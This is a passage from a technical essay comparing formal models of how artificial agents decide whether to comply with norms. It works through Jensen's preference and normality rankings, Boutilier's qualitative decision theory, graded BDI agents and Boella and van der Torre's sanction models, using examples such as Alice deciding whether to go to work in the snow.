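- If only EC(x) is tolerable, it holds in one of the best worlds where x or y is true, and EC(y) holds in none of them. The best world for EC(x) is therefore better than the best world for EC(y).
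- If both are tolerable, their best worlds are equally good.
- If neither is tolerable, the definition already tells the agent to compare their best worlds.

In each case, the agent prefers the influence whose best world ranks higher, and the separate test for tolerance does not change the result. All the worlds are in one transitive ranking, so these preferences cannot form a cycle, and at least one influence ranks first. In the example above, a and p are both true in the second-best world. The best worlds for "b and q" and "c and r" rank below third, so the agent chooses a.

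Another possible repair is to leave x out of EC(x) but use the same condition, such as "a or b or c", for every comparison. This also rules out cycles, but it can lead to a worse choice. The best world that meets this condition contains a and q, so only q is tolerable and the agent chooses b, even though that world combines q with a. The agent can then expect b together with q, which ranks below third place.

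Including x also removes the advantage an action has when the agent doesn't know what will happen. EC(carry the parcel) is then "I carry the parcel" instead of ⊤, so the agent compares the best world in which it carries the parcel with the best worlds for its other options. This is still an optimistic way to judge a stranger's request, but carrying the parcel is no longer automatically in Tol.

In the example of the unpaid bill, both readings led to the same decision because the agent disliked the fine more than paying the bill. Suppose the fine is so small that the agent would rather accept it than pay the bill. Its best world is still the one where it keeps its money without a fine, but keeping the money with a fine now comes second and paying the bill comes third. If EC leaves out the influence, the agent compares "no fine" with "fine". Only "no fine" is true in the best world, so Tol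 contains only paying the bill, and the agent pays it to avoid a fine that it would rather accept. If EC includes the influence, the agent compares "I pay and get no fine" with "I keep the money and get a fine". Neither is true in the best world, but the second ranks higher, so the agent keeps its money.

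## Where do the preference and expectation orderings come from?

Jensen's agent needs both rankings before it can decide anything, and few people could write them out by hand. Someone who says "if it snows, I would rather stay at home" has probably never compared a snowy day at work with an early finish to every other possibility. Jensen therefore gives a procedure that builds a ranking from simple rules like this. The agent runs it once on rules about what it prefers and once on rules about what is normal. The rules about what is normal come from the agent's surroundings, such as its organisation and other agents.

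### From rules to a ranking

A rule is a pair (φ, ψ), which means "if φ, then preferably ψ" for preferences and "if φ, then normally ψ" for expectations. If the rule has no condition, φ is ⊤. A ranking respects the rule if ψ is true in all the highest-ranked of the worlds where φ is true.

As Boutilier's conditionals also hold when φ is impossible, a program could satisfy any rule by deleting worlds. Jensen does not allow this, because someone who states a preference about snow presumably thinks that it could snow. His procedure has five steps:

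1. Collect the relevant basic statements. These are the ones in the agent's influences, the ones that share a rule with them, the ones that share a rule with those, and so on.
2. Build a world for every combination of true and false.
3. Delete the worlds that the designer has listed as impossible.
4. Give each rule a score for how specific it is, and sort the rules from the highest score to the lowest.
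5. Apply the rules in that order.

Every world starts with the value 1, and higher values are better. To apply a rule, the agent finds the worlds where φ and ψ are both true and raises them to one more than the current highest value. It then locks the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false below the ones it has just raised. A locked world can't rise again. If the agent can't raise any world, it discards the rule.

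Suppose the only rules are "if it snows, preferably stay at home" and "preferably no snow", and staying at home means not working. This gives four worlds, with or without snow and at home or at work. The rule about staying at home is applied first because it is more specific. It raises the snowy day at home to 2 and locks the snowy day at work at 1. The other rule then raises both days without snow to 3 and locks both snowy days. The final ranking puts the days without snow at the top, then the snowy day at home, then the snowy day at work.

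Specific rules have to go first. If "preferably no snow" went first, it would lock both snowy days immediately. The rule about staying at home would then have no world left to raise, and the agent would discard it even though the two rules are compatible.

Jensen proves that applying a new rule never undoes an earlier one. Once the agent has applied a rule, every world that breaks it stays where it is, and the worlds the agent raised never move down. But the locks are stricter than this guarantee requires. In the reverse order, the agent could have moved the snowy day at home above the snowy day at work and still kept both below the clear days. The procedure has no such intermediate move, so a world that breaks one rule is not raised for satisfying later rules.

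### Scores, ties and the number of worlds

A rule's score is the number of basic statements in it plus the number of times it uses "not", "and" or "or", minus one if the rule has no condition. "If it snows, do not work" scores 3, for "snow", "not" and "work". "No snow" has no condition, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1.

Longer rules are often more specific, but not always. Suppose a snowplough driver has the rules "if it snows or rains, stay at home" and "if it snows, go to work". The second rule is the exception and should be applied first, but it scores only 2. The general rule scores 5 because it contains an "or" and a "not" ("stay at home" is written as "not go to work"). The agent therefore applies the general rule first, which locks every snowy or rainy world where the driver works, and then has to discard the exception. In the opposite order, the agent could keep both rules.

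When rules have equal scores, the procedure applies them in an arbitrary order. Jensen gives the example of "preferably A" and "preferably B". Both orders put the world with A and B at the top. If the rule for A goes first, the world with only A comes second, and the worlds with only B and with neither tie for last. If the rule for B goes first, the world with only B comes second instead.

Jensen argues that either ranking is usable because both respect the rules. If one order leads the agent to discard a rule, it can try another, and if every order leads it to discard one, some of the rules probably contradict each other. Retrying would not help the snowplough driver, because it only rearranges rules with equal scores. Nor does it settle which of two successful rankings the agent should use. This choice can matter if the agent can't reach its best world, because it may then have to choose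 between the worlds that the two rankings order differently. Jensen accepts that a deterministic procedure would be better. System Z, which Boutilier uses to complete a ranking, has this advantage because it produces a unique ordering from any consistent set of rules.

A more practical limit is the number of worlds, which doubles with every basic statement, so thirty statements give over a billion worlds. Jensen admits that the method may be inefficient in complex cases. Step 1 is meant to help by leaving out irrelevant statements, since an agent's preferences about work may not matter at a family party. But one shared statement is enough to connect two topics. If Alice has a rule about staying at home in the snow and another about skipping family parties in the snow, her decision about work also has to include the statements about parties, because both rules mention snow.

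### Alice's rules and her eight worlds

In the simplest version of Alice's case, which Jensen presented in 2012, the only statements are "it snows" and "Alice works". She stays at home if it snows. If it doesn't, she is undecided, because neither her preferences nor the consequences she expects favour one option. Adding the possibility of dismissal makes her go to work. The final version also lets her leave work early, and Jensen gives her four preference rules:

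| Alice's preference | Score |
|---|---|
| If it snows, do not work | 3 |
| If I work, leave early | 2 |
| Do not get fired | 1 |
| No snow | 1 |

Five other rules describe what is normal:

| Expectation | Score |
|---|---|
| If it snows, an agent does not work and does not get fired | 6 |
| If it does not snow and an agent does not work, it gets fired | 6 |
| If an agent works, it does not get fired | 3 |
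| An agent does not leave early | 1 |
| An agent works | 0 |

The search for relevant statements has to cover both lists. In Alice's list of preferences, "fired" appears in a rule by itself, so a search that started from "work" and used only that list would never find it.

Four statements give 16 worlds. Jensen rules out worlds where Alice works although she has been fired, and worlds where she leaves early without having gone to work. Each restriction removes four worlds, which leaves eight. The next table shows how the preference values of these eight worlds change as the agent applies Alice's rules from left to right. An asterisk marks a locked world, and "clear" means that it isn't snowing.

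| World | Snow: stay at home | Work: leave early | Not fired | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, works, leaves early | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Clear, at home, not fired | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Snow, at home, not fired | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4* |
| Snow, at home, fired | 2 | 2 | 2* | 2* |
| Clear, works a full day | 1 | 1* | 1* | 1* |
| Clear, at home, fired | 1 | 1 | 1* | 1* |
| Snow, works, leaves early | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* |
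| Snow, works a full day | 1* | 1* | 1* | 1* |

The last column has two worlds at the top, then one, then one more, then four at the bottom, as in Jensen's published ranking. "Not fired" and "no snow" have the same score, but only putting them in this order produces his ranking.

The expectation rules produce the following values:

| Expectation value | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 6 | Clear, works a full day |
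| 5 | Snow, at home, not fired; clear, at home, fired |
| 4 | Clear, works, leaves early |
| 1 | The other four |

Two of these rules also tie, with a score of 6, but their order does not matter because each raises one world, and the later rule against leaving early moves both worlds to the same value.

### Alice's decision with and without snow

If Alice believes that it is snowing, she ignores the clear worlds. The best remaining world is the one where she is at home and still has her job, so Pref contains only staying at home. She does not expect to get fired for either option, so both have tolerable consequences and belong to Tol. Staying at home is the only influence in both Pref and Tol, so she stays at home.

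If she believes that it isn't snowing, two of the four clear worlds tie for first place. In one she leaves work early, and in the other she is at home and has not been fired. Pref therefore contains both influences. Her desire to stay at home only puts "stay at home" on the list of influences, and none of her preference rules favours home over work on a clear day.

The expected consequences determine whether Alice goes to work. In the most normal clear world where she works, she does a full day and keeps her job, while in the most normal clear world where she stays at home, she gets fired. Jensen concludes that only going to work has tolerable consequences, so Tol contains only work, and Alice goes.

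If Alice also had the rule "preferably do not work", Pref would contain only staying at home on a clear day. Tol would still contain only work, so Alice would go to work against her own preference.

Jensen points out that Alice is neither social nor selfish by type, because with the same rules she breaks the obligation in the snow and fulfils it on a clear day.

### The clear day with the influence counted

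Like Jensen's, the calculation for the clear day leaves the influence out of its own expected consequences, although his definition includes it. Jensen also counts the absence of snow, which his definition excludes because Alice can't control the weather. Including the weather makes no difference because it is the same in every world she is still considering, but omitting the influence does affect the result.

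Without the influence, the expected consequences of going to work are "not fired" and "does not leave early". Both are true in only one of the best clear worlds, where Alice is at home and has not been fired. The consequences of working therefore count as tolerable because of a world where she doesn't work.

Once the agent counts the influence, each option's expected consequences describe exactly one clear world:

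| | Go to work | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Expected consequences | Works, not fired, does not leave early | Does not work, fired, does not leave early |
| World they describe | Clear, works a full day | Clear, at home, fired |
| True in one of the best clear worlds? | No | No |
| Preference value, "not fired" applied first | 1 | 1 |
| Preference value, "no snow" applied first | 1 | 4 |

Neither option's consequences are tolerable now, so the agent compares the two worlds directly. Both have the value 1 in the published ranking. Tol and Pref each contain both influences, so Alice is undecided and has to pick one arbitrarily.

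The other order gives a worse result. "No snow" raises to 4 every clear world that isn't yet locked, including the one where Alice is at home and fired. It does not raise the full day's work, which the rule about leaving early has already locked at 1. "Not fired" then raises the two best worlds to 5 and leaves getting fired at 4. Getting fired now ranks above a full day's work, so Tol contains only staying at home, and Alice stays at home expecting to lose her job. The published result, that she goes to work, therefore depends on the agent leaving the influence out. Without it, she goes to work in both orders.

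When it snows, counting the influence does not change the result, because the world she expects if she stays at home is the best snowy world.

The choice between the two orders can depend on trivial differences in wording. Suppose the designer replaces "fired" with its opposite, "employed". "Do not get fired" becomes "be employed", which has no "not" and scores 0 instead of 1. "No snow" still scores 1, so it now always goes first. An agent that counts the influence would then stay at home.

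### Why a full day's work ranks so low

The problem comes from Alice's wish to leave early. The wish sounds minor, but its rule doesn't specify how much it matters, and the lock the rule creates keeps a full day's work on a clear day at the lowest value. Without this rule, that day would rise to the top level with the other worlds where it is clear and she has a job, and she would go to work under both readings and in both orders. System Z does not solve the problem. Applied to Alice's four rules, it also ranks a full day's work on a clear day level with dismissal on a clear day, because each breaks one rule of the lowest rank.

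A designer can supply the missing comparison by adding the rule "if I either work a full day or get fired, preferably I do not get fired". The agent applies this rule first because it scores 8, raising the two worlds with a full day's work to 2 and fixing both worlds with dismissal at 1. After the agent has applied the other four rules, a full day's work on a clear day is still at 2 and dismissal at 1, whichever of the tied rules goes first. Alice then goes to work even if the agent counts the influence. But the designer has to notice that the comparison is missing, and repairing BOID's selfish Alice required the same kind of foresight.

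The expectation rules offer another way to avoid the problem, because the forecast of a full day's work is doubtful. The forecast comes from the rule that agents do not leave early, which Jensen explains by saying that agents "are not expected to leave early". But an employer may expect staff to stay in the sense of requiring it, without predicting that they will, and the procedure treats this requirement as a prediction.

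Alice's preferences contradict that prediction. Once she is at work on a clear day, only two worlds remain: she works a full day or she leaves early. She prefers to leave early and does not expect to get fired in either world, so under the decision procedure she leaves. Jensen says in the 2012 talk that leaving early does not get her fired. If she took this into account before setting out, the world she expected from going to work would be one of her two favourites. She would then go to work under both readings, without any new preference rule.

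## What makes an outcome intolerable?

In Boutilier's logic, an outcome is intolerable if it occurs in none of the best worlds under consideration. On a clear day, Alice neither works a full day nor gets fired in either of her two best worlds, so both outcomes are intolerable. The definition has no degrees, so they are equally intolerable. This differs from everyday speech, where an outcome is intolerable if it is so bad that one must avoid it, which may be true of losing a job but not of working a full day.

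Jensen uses both senses. He recommends choosing an influence with tolerable consequences as the safest decision, and gives getting fired as an example of a severe consequence. He also writes that an agent might tolerate going to work even though it prefers to stay at home, which is true in the everyday sense. But in the next sentence he defines a situation as tolerated when the agent does not prefer the opposite. By that definition, an agent that prefers to stay at home can't tolerate going to work.

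### A test without a threshold

Because the logical sense depends on the best worlds, a single unrealistic wish can make the expected consequences of every option intolerable. Suppose Alice would like a bonus, which she could influence but never expects to get. All her best worlds include a bonus, so "no bonus" is intolerable. She expects no bonus whether she works or stays at home, so the expected consequences of both options are false in all her best worlds and therefore intolerable, whatever else they include.

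Jensen's agent then compares the two forecasts by preference alone. This is reasonable, because someone with only bad options still has to choose one. But it also means that no outcome is bad enough for the agent to rule it out. If every option leads to a disaster, the agent chooses the mildest one the same way it would choose between two good outcomes.

An outcome can also become tolerable without getting better. If Alice learns that she has lost her job and can't get it back, every world she still considers possible includes the dismissal, so the dismissal is tolerable given what she knows. In Jensen's published ranking, being fired can be tolerable even while she could still keep her job. If on a clear day she must either work a full day or get fired, the two worlds rank equally, so both outcomes are tolerable.

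### Keeping the job at all costs

Boutilier's strict preference, which he uses for wishes that should be met no matter what, comes closer to the everyday sense of "intolerable". If Alice strictly prefers to keep her job, every world where she keeps it ranks above every world where she doesn't, so losing it is intolerable under any condition where she could still keep it.

This would change Jensen's ranking, in which getting fired on a snowy day ranks above working a full day on a clear one. Alice keeps her job in six of her eight worlds, and all six would now rank above the two in which she is fired. She would therefore go to work on a clear day, whether or not the agent counts an influence among its own consequences. On a snowy day she would still stay at home, because she does not expect to be fired for it.

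Boutilier keeps the worst worlds in the model because events outside the agent's control may bring them about, and the agent then needs to know which of them are better. If Alice gets fired anyway, she can still prefer a clear day to a snowy one.

Nothing can outweigh a strict preference. Suppose the road to work is icy and Alice expects to break her leg if she drives. A world with a job and a broken leg ranks above every world without the job, so she drives. She can't fix this by adding an equally strict preference for staying unhurt, because the two preferences would rank "job, broken leg" and "no job, unhurt" in opposite orders. Boutilier allows designers to give strict preferences an order of priority, but the lower one then applies only between worlds that are equal on the higher one. This settles conflicts between strict preferences by a fixed priority of the kind that BOID uses.

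### Deleting the worlds where Alice gets fired

A designer might try to make dismissal unacceptable by adding "Alice gets fired" to the list of impossible situations. Jensen's procedure deletes the worlds in which those situations occur.

This would have the opposite effect. The procedure discards any rule that no remaining world can satisfy, including the rule that an agent normally gets fired if it stays at home on a clear day. In the only remaining clear world where Alice is at home, she keeps her job, so she expects to keep it whatever she does. If she leaves the influence out of her expected consequences, both options are tolerable and she is undecided. If she includes it, only staying at home leads to one of her best worlds, so she stays at home. Her employer can still fire her, and she would then have a belief that fits none of her worlds.

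Deleting a world from the model represents it as impossible rather than unacceptable, so to rule out an unacceptable outcome, a designer has to keep it in the model and remove the actions that lead to it.

### A separate scale for rejection

A single ranking has no neutral point, so it can't distinguish what an agent rejects from what the agent merely likes less. Casali, Godo and Sierra's *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences* therefore uses two scales, both from 0 to 1. D⁺φ is how satisfied the agent would be if φ became true, and D⁻φ is how disgusted it would be. If D⁻φ is 1, every situation where φ is true is totally unacceptable to the agent. If both are 0, the agent does not care about φ.

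Preferences with separate positive and negative sides are called bipolar. Casali and colleagues take the idea from work by Salem Benferhat and others in possibilistic logic, which combines degrees mainly by taking the lowest or highest instead of adding or multiplying them. Each world w has a degree of satisfaction, π⁺(w), and a degree of rejection, π⁻(w). D⁺φ and D⁻φ are the lowest values of π⁺ and π⁻, respectively, among the worlds where φ is true. However φ comes about, its satisfaction is therefore at least D⁺φ and its rejection at least D⁻φ.

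In an example from Casali and colleagues, María wants her software agent to book a trip from Buenos Aires. She desires a mountain destination with degree 0.8 and rejects travelling more than 1,000 kilometres with degree 0.7. A mountain resort beyond that distance therefore has a satisfaction of at least 0.8 and a rejection of at least 0.7. Casali and colleagues accept that both values can be high, since the trip combines something she strongly wants with something she strongly rejects.

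The two scales affect the agent's choice at different stages. The planner accepts a plan only if the plan achieves a sufficiently strong desire and the agent rejects none of its after-effects more than very slightly. The agent then scores each remaining plan by r × (u(d) − c), where r is the probability that the plan satisfies the desire, u(d) is how much the user would pay for a desire of degree d, and c is the plan's cost. The agent rescales the result to between 0 and 1 and carries out the plan with the highest score.

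Unlike Jensen's method, the planner has a threshold for intolerable outcomes. If Alice rejects dismissal to degree 1, the planner discards staying at home on a clear day, however much she wants to stay there. Rejections only remove plans, so the planner proposes going to work only if that would fulfil one of Alice's positive desires. If every plan gets her fired, the planner proposes nothing, whereas Jensen's agent would choose the least bad plan.

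The designer also has to set the limit at the right level. If it is very small, a plan whose after-effect Alice rejects to degree 0.2 fails just like one whose after-effect she rejects to degree 1, so a mild disappointment again counts the same as a disaster. If the designer raises the limit to 0.5, the mild rejection no longer affects the decision, because the score does not include rejections.

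### When a desire includes something unacceptable

Benferhat and colleagues also proposed a coherence condition, which Casali and colleagues offer as an optional addition. Under this condition, an agent can't desire a world more than it tolerates that world, where tolerance is 1 minus the degree of rejection (π⁺(w) ≤ 1 − π⁻(w)). This is a third sense of "tolerate", and the only one that has degrees. Under a stricter option, an agent can't desire a world at all if it rejects that world to any degree.

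Casali and colleagues illustrate the condition with the example of María, whose desire to go climbing had a degree of at least 0.8 but who rejects climbing to degree 1 after breaking her ankle. Her agent can store both attitudes unless the condition is imposed, which makes them inconsistent and forces the agent to revise them, for example by dropping the desire to climb. But María's original wishes already violated the condition, because the degrees for a distant mountain resort add up to at least 1.5.

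The same problem arises for Alice. If she rejects dismissal to degree 1, the condition allows no satisfaction in any world where she gets fired, including one where she is at home. Since D⁺ takes the lowest value, her desire to stay at home must then have degree 0. She can still desire "at home and not fired", but the designer has to write that exception into the desire, along with exceptions for a fire at home or a burst pipe if she totally rejects those too. Without the condition, the designer can leave the desire as it is and let the planner remove the unacceptable ways of fulfilling it.

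### Running across the freeway

None of these representations protects an agent from a disaster it does not expect. In Boutilier's example, an agent can run across a freeway or walk to a crosswalk, which takes five minutes longer. Its default rule says that if it runs, it will reach the other side safely. Because the agent treats this conclusion as certain, it compares only arriving early with arriving late, and so it runs.

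A strict preference for avoiding accidents would not stop the agent from running, because it expects no accident whether it runs or not. Jensen's agent would also run, because it predicts consequences only from the most normal worlds. Casali and colleagues' planner checks for an accident only if the designer lists one as an after-effect of running. Listing every conceivable accident would leave the agent with hardly any plans.

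Boutilier acknowledges that the agent should weigh the five minutes against the risk. To do so, it would need to know how a step down in preference compares with a step down in normality, and the user's statements do not provide this. He still defends the method where no such comparison is available, because it lets an agent work out what is probably true and then decide what to do, much as engineers often separate estimating a system's state from controlling it. He also suggests that people usually have the stakes in mind when they state a default.

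### How wrong the defaults can be

Boutilier works out when it is safe to treat defaults as certain. He supposes that the outcomes do have utilities and that worlds on the same level of the ranking have about the same utility. His result uses three numbers:

- **ε** is the probability that the default conclusions behind the decision are false.
- **δ** is the smallest difference in utility between two neighbouring levels.
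- **Δ** is the difference in utility between the best level and the worst.

Let u be the utility of the outcome that the agent expects from its chosen action. If the defaults are true, the action produces u, and if they are false, it produces the worst outcome at worst. Any action that the agent ranked lower produces at most u − δ if the defaults are true, and the best outcome at best if they are false. The lower-ranked action can therefore beat the chosen one by at most εΔ − (1 − ε)δ in expected utility. The agent's choice is guaranteed to be at least as good if:

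(1 − ε)δ ≥ εΔ

If the defaults are wrong 1% of the time and the smallest gap is 1, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 0.01Δ, so the guarantee ends when the range Δ reaches 99. If the defaults are wrong only 0.1% of the time, it ends at 999.

In the freeway example, suppose arriving late has a utility of 0, arriving early has 1, and being hit by a car has −9,999. The range is 10,000. If one run in a thousand ends in an accident, the left side of the condition is 0.999 and the right side is 10, so the guarantee fails. Running has an expected utility of 0.999 − 9.999 = −9, so the agent should use the crosswalk. The guarantee holds only if the risk of an accident is at most 1 in 10,001.

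The guarantee can fail even when no outcome is disastrous. Seven basic statements give 128 possible worlds. If each world is worth at least 1 more than the next best, the range from worst to best is at least 127, which is too wide for the guarantee to hold when defaults are wrong 1% of the time. The agent's choice may still be right when the guarantee fails, because the calculation assumes that the chosen action turns out as badly as possible and the alternative as well as possible.

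The agent can't check the condition because its rankings contain neither ε nor Δ, so the designer who writes the defaults has to check it. "Running across is safe" may be true 999 times out of 1,000 and still be too unreliable to include, because the one failure is so harmful. If the designer leaves it out, the agent no longer knows whether it will get across safely and needs a way to decide under that uncertainty.

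### Preparing for the worst

Boutilier's usual method is optimistic in such cases: it picks the action that could lead to the best outcome. He proves that the method permits a complete course of action exactly when that course is tolerable given the facts that the agent can't influence. "Tolerable" here means only that the best outcome is still possible. If the agent doesn't know whether it will rain, leaving its umbrella at home is tolerable and taking it is not, even though leaving it might lead to the worst outcome.

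Under the cautious strategy, the agent instead picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best. If it takes its umbrella, the worst outcome is carrying the umbrella on a dry day, which ranks third of the four outcomes. If it leaves the umbrella at home, the worst outcome is getting caught in the rain, which ranks fourth. A cautious agent therefore takes the umbrella.

This strategy ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Suppose that a car could also hit the agent at the crosswalk, though this is much less likely than on the open road:

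| Action | If no car hits the agent | If a car hits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run across | Arrives early (first) | Injured (fourth) |
| Use the crosswalk | Arrives late (second) | Injured (fourth) |
| Stay on this side | Does not arrive (third) | Does not apply |

The cautious agent stays where it is. If it has to cross, running ties with using the crosswalk, because both have the same worst outcome. Boutilier recommends taking advantage of the chance that the worst won't happen, for example by choosing the tied action with the best possible outcome. Here the agent would run, so its caution would make no difference.

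Boutilier thinks the cautious strategy suits games against an opponent who will try to bring about the worst outcome, and optimism suits situations where a cooperative partner controls what the agent can't. Weather and traffic fit neither case. The cautious strategy can also take more computation. An optimistic agent can choose its actions one at a time, checking that each addition is tolerable, but a cautious agent may have to compare every possible combination of actions.

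An agent can avoid unnecessary precautions by finding out more before it acts. Boutilier counts an observation as valuable if it could change the agent's choice. A cautious agent that doesn't know whether it will rain benefits from phoning the weather office, because a dry forecast would let it leave its umbrella at home. An optimistic agent benefits too, because a forecast of rain would make it take the umbrella. Some observations are valuable only in combination. If the freeway has two carriageways, the agent might know it is safe to run across after seeing that both are clear, but not after checking only one.

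Caution does not protect an agent when a default it has accepted is wrong, because the strategy considers only outcomes that fit the agent's default conclusions about what it can't influence. For example, an agent that has concluded there will be no traffic does not include an accident among its worst cases.

### Making room for surprising disasters

Another solution is to let an unlikely outcome count if it is bad enough. *Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) describes a framework that can consider surprising worlds when their desirability is extreme. Users state their desires in the form "desire α by ε degrees if β", where ε is the strength of the desire rather than a probability of error. More specific desires can override general ones. The system can then determine whether the user would prefer one outcome to another in a given situation.

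With Pearl's order-of-magnitude method, an agent can also ignore a remote risk without ignoring every unexpected one. But the method needs a common scale for surprise and utility, so someone has to decide how many degrees of surprise to assign to an accident.

According to Perny (2013), expected utility shares this need for a common scale with qualitative utility, a more ordinal alternative that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed in 1995. He says Boutilier's method is one of several that avoid the common scale by comparing actions only in the most plausible situations. He also includes Tan and Pearl's framework in this group, although it can make exceptions for extreme outcomes.

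### What rankings alone can't do

In *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) investigated whether a better rule could handle unlikely disasters and still use only rankings. Their method starts from a ranking of events by likelihood and a separate ranking of consequences by how good they are. It prefers one action to another if the situations where the first does better are together more likely than those where the second does better. This rule looks sound and keeps many of the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage used to justify expected utility.

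However, Dubois and colleagues show that the method is inconsistent with representing uncertainty by probabilities. The problem is the same as with the three booksellers. Suppose light, normal and heavy traffic are equally likely, and a driver ranks three routes like this:

| Rank | Light traffic | Normal traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

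A is better than B in two of the three situations, B is better than C in two, and C is better than A in two. The driver's preferences are circular, even with only one source of motivation, because the possible situations are now counted like votes.

Such cycles can't arise if each situation is more plausible than all the less plausible ones together. Default reasoning treats uncertainty this way, and Dubois and colleagues find that their method leads to uncertainty of this kind. But then the choice between two actions depends only on the most plausible situation in which they differ. On the freeway, that is the situation where no car comes, so the agent runs, no matter how bad an accident would be.

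Dubois and colleagues conclude that the method either leaves many choices undecided or leads to very risky decisions. They call their negative results preliminary, and the results do not rule out the cautious strategy, which does not use likelihood. But the results suggest that Boutilier's freeway problem goes beyond an oversight in one logic. An agent that knows only how its outcomes rank by preference and by likelihood cannot tell whether an accident is bad enough to outweigh its low likelihood.

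Boutilier suggests supplying this information only where the agent needs it. Suppose a user tells a robot to run across the street while fetching coffee, because this saves three minutes. The robot can infer that running is also worth the risk when it has to meet a courier deadline, which matters more than coffee. The user has compared one risk with one benefit, and the robot can apply that comparison to other cases without numbers. If the user also told it to use the crosswalk when nothing is urgent, the robot would know when the risk is too high.

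## How should an agent treat a sanction that may not come?

The normality ordering in Jensen's model can show that late payers normally get fined, but not how often. A creditor who fines every late payer and one who fines nine out of ten can produce the same ordering, and so the same decision. If a creditor fines only half of them, the designer has to decide whether a fine still counts as normal. Depending on that choice, the agent either treats the fine as certain or leaves it out of its expected consequences.

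An agent could do better by working out whether the creditor would actually choose to impose the fine, or by using a probability.

### Predicting what the authority will do

Boella and van der Torre, in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, treat a sanction as a decision by the authority behind a norm. They study online communities whose members share resources such as files. Each provider controls its own resources, so the community can't force providers to follow its policies and has to motivate them instead. An agent subject to a norm attributes beliefs, desires and goals to the authority and uses them to predict how it will respond. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance", and it only requires the authority to behave as if it had these attitudes.

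The authority decides whether an act counts as a violation and whether to punish it. These decisions are separate because an act is an offence only under an institution's rules. *Reasoning about constitutive norms in BDI agents*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, gives the example of driving faster than 50 km/h in a Spanish town, which counts as a driving offence.

Applied to the unpaid bill, the definition of an obligation with a sanction has six conditions. The agent believes that:

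1. The authority has the goal that the agent pays.
2. If the agent does not pay, the authority has the goal of counting this as a violation.
3. The authority desires that there are no violations.
4. If the authority counts something as a violation, it has the goal of imposing the fine.
5. The authority desires not to impose fines.
6. The agent itself desires not to be fined.

The authority also desires everything it has as a goal. Conditions 3 and 5 stop it from accusing and fining people who have paid.

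The agent chooses first, based on what it thinks the authority will do next. If the authority answers to a higher authority, the agent must also predict what that authority expects the higher one to do. The chain ends with an authority that nobody supervises.

### Counting the desires that a decision leaves unreached

To choose between decisions, the agents compare what each would leave unfulfilled. Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, set out a rule-based version of this method. Desires are rules of the form x ⇒ y, meaning "if x, then I want y", and each agent ranks its desires by priority. A desire is unreached if the expected consequences of a decision include x but not y. In symbols, where E(δ) is the set of expected consequences of the decision δ:

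U(δ) = {x ⇒ y : E(δ) implies x but does not imply y}

To compare two decisions, the agent considers only the desires that one decision leaves unreached and the other doesn't. It rejects the decision that leaves the highest-priority one unreached. Suppose someone wants a car and, if they have a car, wants a parking space, but no space is available. Buying the car leaves the desire for a parking space unreached, and not buying it leaves the desire for a car unreached. If the desire for a parking space has higher priority, they don't buy the car.

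One important desire therefore outweighs any number of lesser ones. Boella and van der Torre use a similar comparison but check goals before desires. Conditions 2 and 4 include goals, while conditions 3 and 5 are only desires, so an authority never spares a violator merely because it is reluctant to punish. It leaves a violation it knows about unpunished only if punishing it would interfere with a more important goal.

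In the simplest example, an agent would rather not do what an authority requires, but it cares more about avoiding the sanction. It complies because the authority will count a refusal as a violation and punish the agent. Without the sanction, the agent would refuse.

The order in which the agents decide matters. Dastani and van der Torre instead look for decisions in equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own decision. Suppose a debtor pays only if the creditor is pursuing the debt, and the creditor pursues it only if the debtor has not paid. There is then no equilibrium, because one of them would always want to change its decision. But if the debtor decides first and the creditor can see the result, the debtor predicts that not paying will lead to pursuit, and pays.

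### The provider that lets a download pass

In a longer example from Boella and van der Torre, a user wants to download a file. The provider that stores the file forbids and punishes downloads, but the community obliges providers to let members download. The provider's relevant goals, from most to least important, are to avoid damage to its system, to avoid being judged a violator by the community, and to treat downloads as violations.

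Suppose the user downloads the file. The provider predicts how the community will react to each response:

| Provider's response | Community's reaction | Goal this leaves unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the user | Counts this as a violation | Not being held in violation |
| Let the download pass | None | Treating downloads as violations |

The provider lets the download pass because it cares more about not being held in violation. Without the community's policy, it would have punished the user.

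The user would download the file either way, because it wants the file more than it wants to avoid the sanction. A more cautious user, which wants to avoid the sanction more than it wants the file, would not download it if it expected only the provider's rule to apply. If it also knew about the community's policy, it would download the file because it would predict that the provider won't punish it, even though the provider's rule and penalty are the same.

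Pressure from a higher authority can also make a sanction more likely. In another example, a provider allows an exception to its own ban on access, but the community forbids access without exceptions. The provider punishes a user it had given permission to, because the community would otherwise hold the provider in violation.

Boella and van der Torre add a variant in which the provider thinks the user is a hacker who will damage its system. They conclude that the provider would rather be held in violation than let the download go unpunished. This doesn't seem to follow from their rules, in which the download itself causes the damage. By the time the provider decides, punishing the user can't prevent the damage, so it shouldn't affect which option the provider prefers. The provider would need a further belief, for example that excluding the user prevents more damage.

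The method depends on what the authority can observe. The authority assumes that anything it can't observe has stayed the same. If a creditor can see neither the payment nor its result, it still believes the bill is unpaid and fines the debtor, so the fine gives the debtor no reason to pay. For the same reason, the authority doesn't punish damage that nobody can observe.

With this approach, an agent can explain why a sanction might not come and update its prediction when the authority's goals or circumstances change. But the agent needs to know a lot about the authority, and it can't assign a probability to the sanction. In Boella and van der Torre's model, every statement about a predicted state is either true or false, so the agent can't represent a creditor who imposes fines one time in three.

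### Degrees of belief, desire and importance

*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, uses numbers instead. Their n-BDI agent extends the graded agent of Casali and colleagues with one store for norms and another for the particular obligations those norms create. Desires, beliefs and norms all have degrees from 0 to 1. A belief's degree is how certain the agent is of it, and a norm's degree is its salience, meaning its importance in the agent's society.

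Their example is a firefighter in a burning building. A norm obliges firefighters to abort a rescue when it becomes too risky, with no sanction for continuing and no reward for stopping. The firefighter has an intention to continue. It reconsiders in four steps:

1. **Salience.** Three experts rate the norm's importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The firefighter gives less weight to experts who disagree with the others, so the second rating counts least. The weighted average is 0.64.
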